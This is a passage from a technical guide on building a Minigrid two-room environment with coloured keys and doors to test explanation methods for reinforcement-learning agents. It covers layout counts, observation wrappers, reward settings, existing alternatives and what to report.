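The *Tutorial on Creating Environments* from the Farama Foundation, which maintains the library, builds an environment very close to the two rooms. A single layout function draws the outer walls, adds a dividing wall, and places a locked door, a key of the same colour and a goal. For the two-room design, the developer would make the grid 11 cells wide and 6 high including walls, add a key of another colour, and choose the positions at random. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues needed 26 lines for the same function in an environment with coloured objects. The tutorial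 also turns on keyboard control, so the developer can play a few layouts and find mistakes before training an agent.

Some of Minigrid's standard rules would change the design:

- The agent faces one of four directions and has to turn before it moves sideways. This multiplies the number of states by four, to just over three million. It also changes what "nearest" means, because a key three cells straight ahead takes as many steps to reach as one two cells to the side.
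- One of the seven actions is to drop an object. The developer has to disable it, or the agent can put the wrong key down and take the other.
- The agent picks up a key from a neighbouring cell and can't walk over it. If the wrong key lies in the cell in front of the door, an agent with the matching key can't get past. Keeping both keys out of that cell and the starting cell leaves 14 × 13 × 16 = 2,912 layouts.
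- The agent normally sees only a 7×7 area. Minigrid has optional add-ons called wrappers that change this, which the Farama Foundation's *Action Bonus* page documents. One shows the whole grid, including colours. Another also covers the whole grid but lists only the position and type of each object, so the agent couldn't tell the two keys apart.

The standard reward for success is 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ step limit). The tutorial's finished program allows 400 steps, so a 20-step solution earns 0.955 and a blind sweep of 100 steps still earns 0.775. A shorter limit would widen the gap between these rewards.

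Wrappers also help with checking. One reuses seeds, the numbers that start the random generator, to repeat the same layouts. Another replaces some of the agent's actions with random ones, so the agent can't rely on a memorised route, but each check then needs more reruns.

### When an existing environment is better

Building a new environment has the drawbacks that Patterson and colleagues describe, so a developer should first look for an existing one that can distinguish between the explanations of interest. The Farama Foundation's *Door Key* page describes a Minigrid world with a key, a locked door and a goal, available in four sizes from 5×5 to 16×16. This world is useful for checking whether a training program and an explanation method work at all, but it has only one key, so a developer can't use it to test whether an agent matches colours.

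A developer can also change an existing environment slightly. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026) uses an enlarged version of Minigrid's Unlock, in which an agent fetches a key and opens a door. Readers who know the original can see exactly what changed. For questions about agents that collect more keys than they can use, the chest game of Abdel Sadek and colleagues would be a better starting point than the two rooms.

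Minigrid is simple, which limits the kinds of world a developer can build, and it runs more slowly than game engines written in C++. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues recommend it for early development of a learning method and suggest Crafter once the method is more mature. The same order seems reasonable for explanation methods, provided the developer measures the error rate again in Crafter.

### What to report

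Other researchers should be able to rebuild the environment exactly. *AgentSpec* (2026) gives the type and seed of each of its ten Minigrid tasks, usually the size as well, and the limit of 100 steps per episode. Saying only that an environment follows the Minigrid tutorial would leave the size and step limit unclear, because the tutorial begins with a fragment that sets them to 8 and 256, but its finished program uses 10 and 400. A 20-step solution earns a reward of 0.93 under the first settings and 0.955 under the second.

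The developer should also report how training went. Hilpert and colleagues state their learning rate, how often the cleaning robot acted at random, and that they averaged five runs of 300 episodes with different seeds. For the two rooms, readers would also need the scores for random play and the blind sweep, and the share of training layouts in which the wrong key was nearer. Without that share, they can't tell whether training gave the agent any reason to match colours.

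The developer should report how they drew the sample of explanations, how many they checked and how many were false. They should also report how many planted explanations of each kind there were and how many the checker caught, so that readers can recalculate the bound. If the developer changed the environment after seeing the explanations, they should report this and use new layouts for the final checks.

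The choices in this design add to learning and checking as follows:

| Design choice | What it adds to learning | What it costs in checking |
|---|---|---|
| Key and goal in fixed places | Very little, because a memorised route works | At most 132 states, which a person can read |
| Key and goal in random places, with a step limit | The agent has to look for both | 256 layouts and up to 33,792 states |
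| A second key that doesn't fit | The agent has to choose, and can't undo a mistake | 3,840 layouts and up to 760,320 states, so a person can check only a sample |
| Wrong key nearer in many training layouts | Taking the nearest key no longer works | The developer has to measure how often the explanations disagree |
| Door in either colour | The agent has to compare the key with the door | Twice as many layouts |
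| Minigrid's turning | The agent has to plan its turns | Four times as many states, and distances in steps instead of cells |
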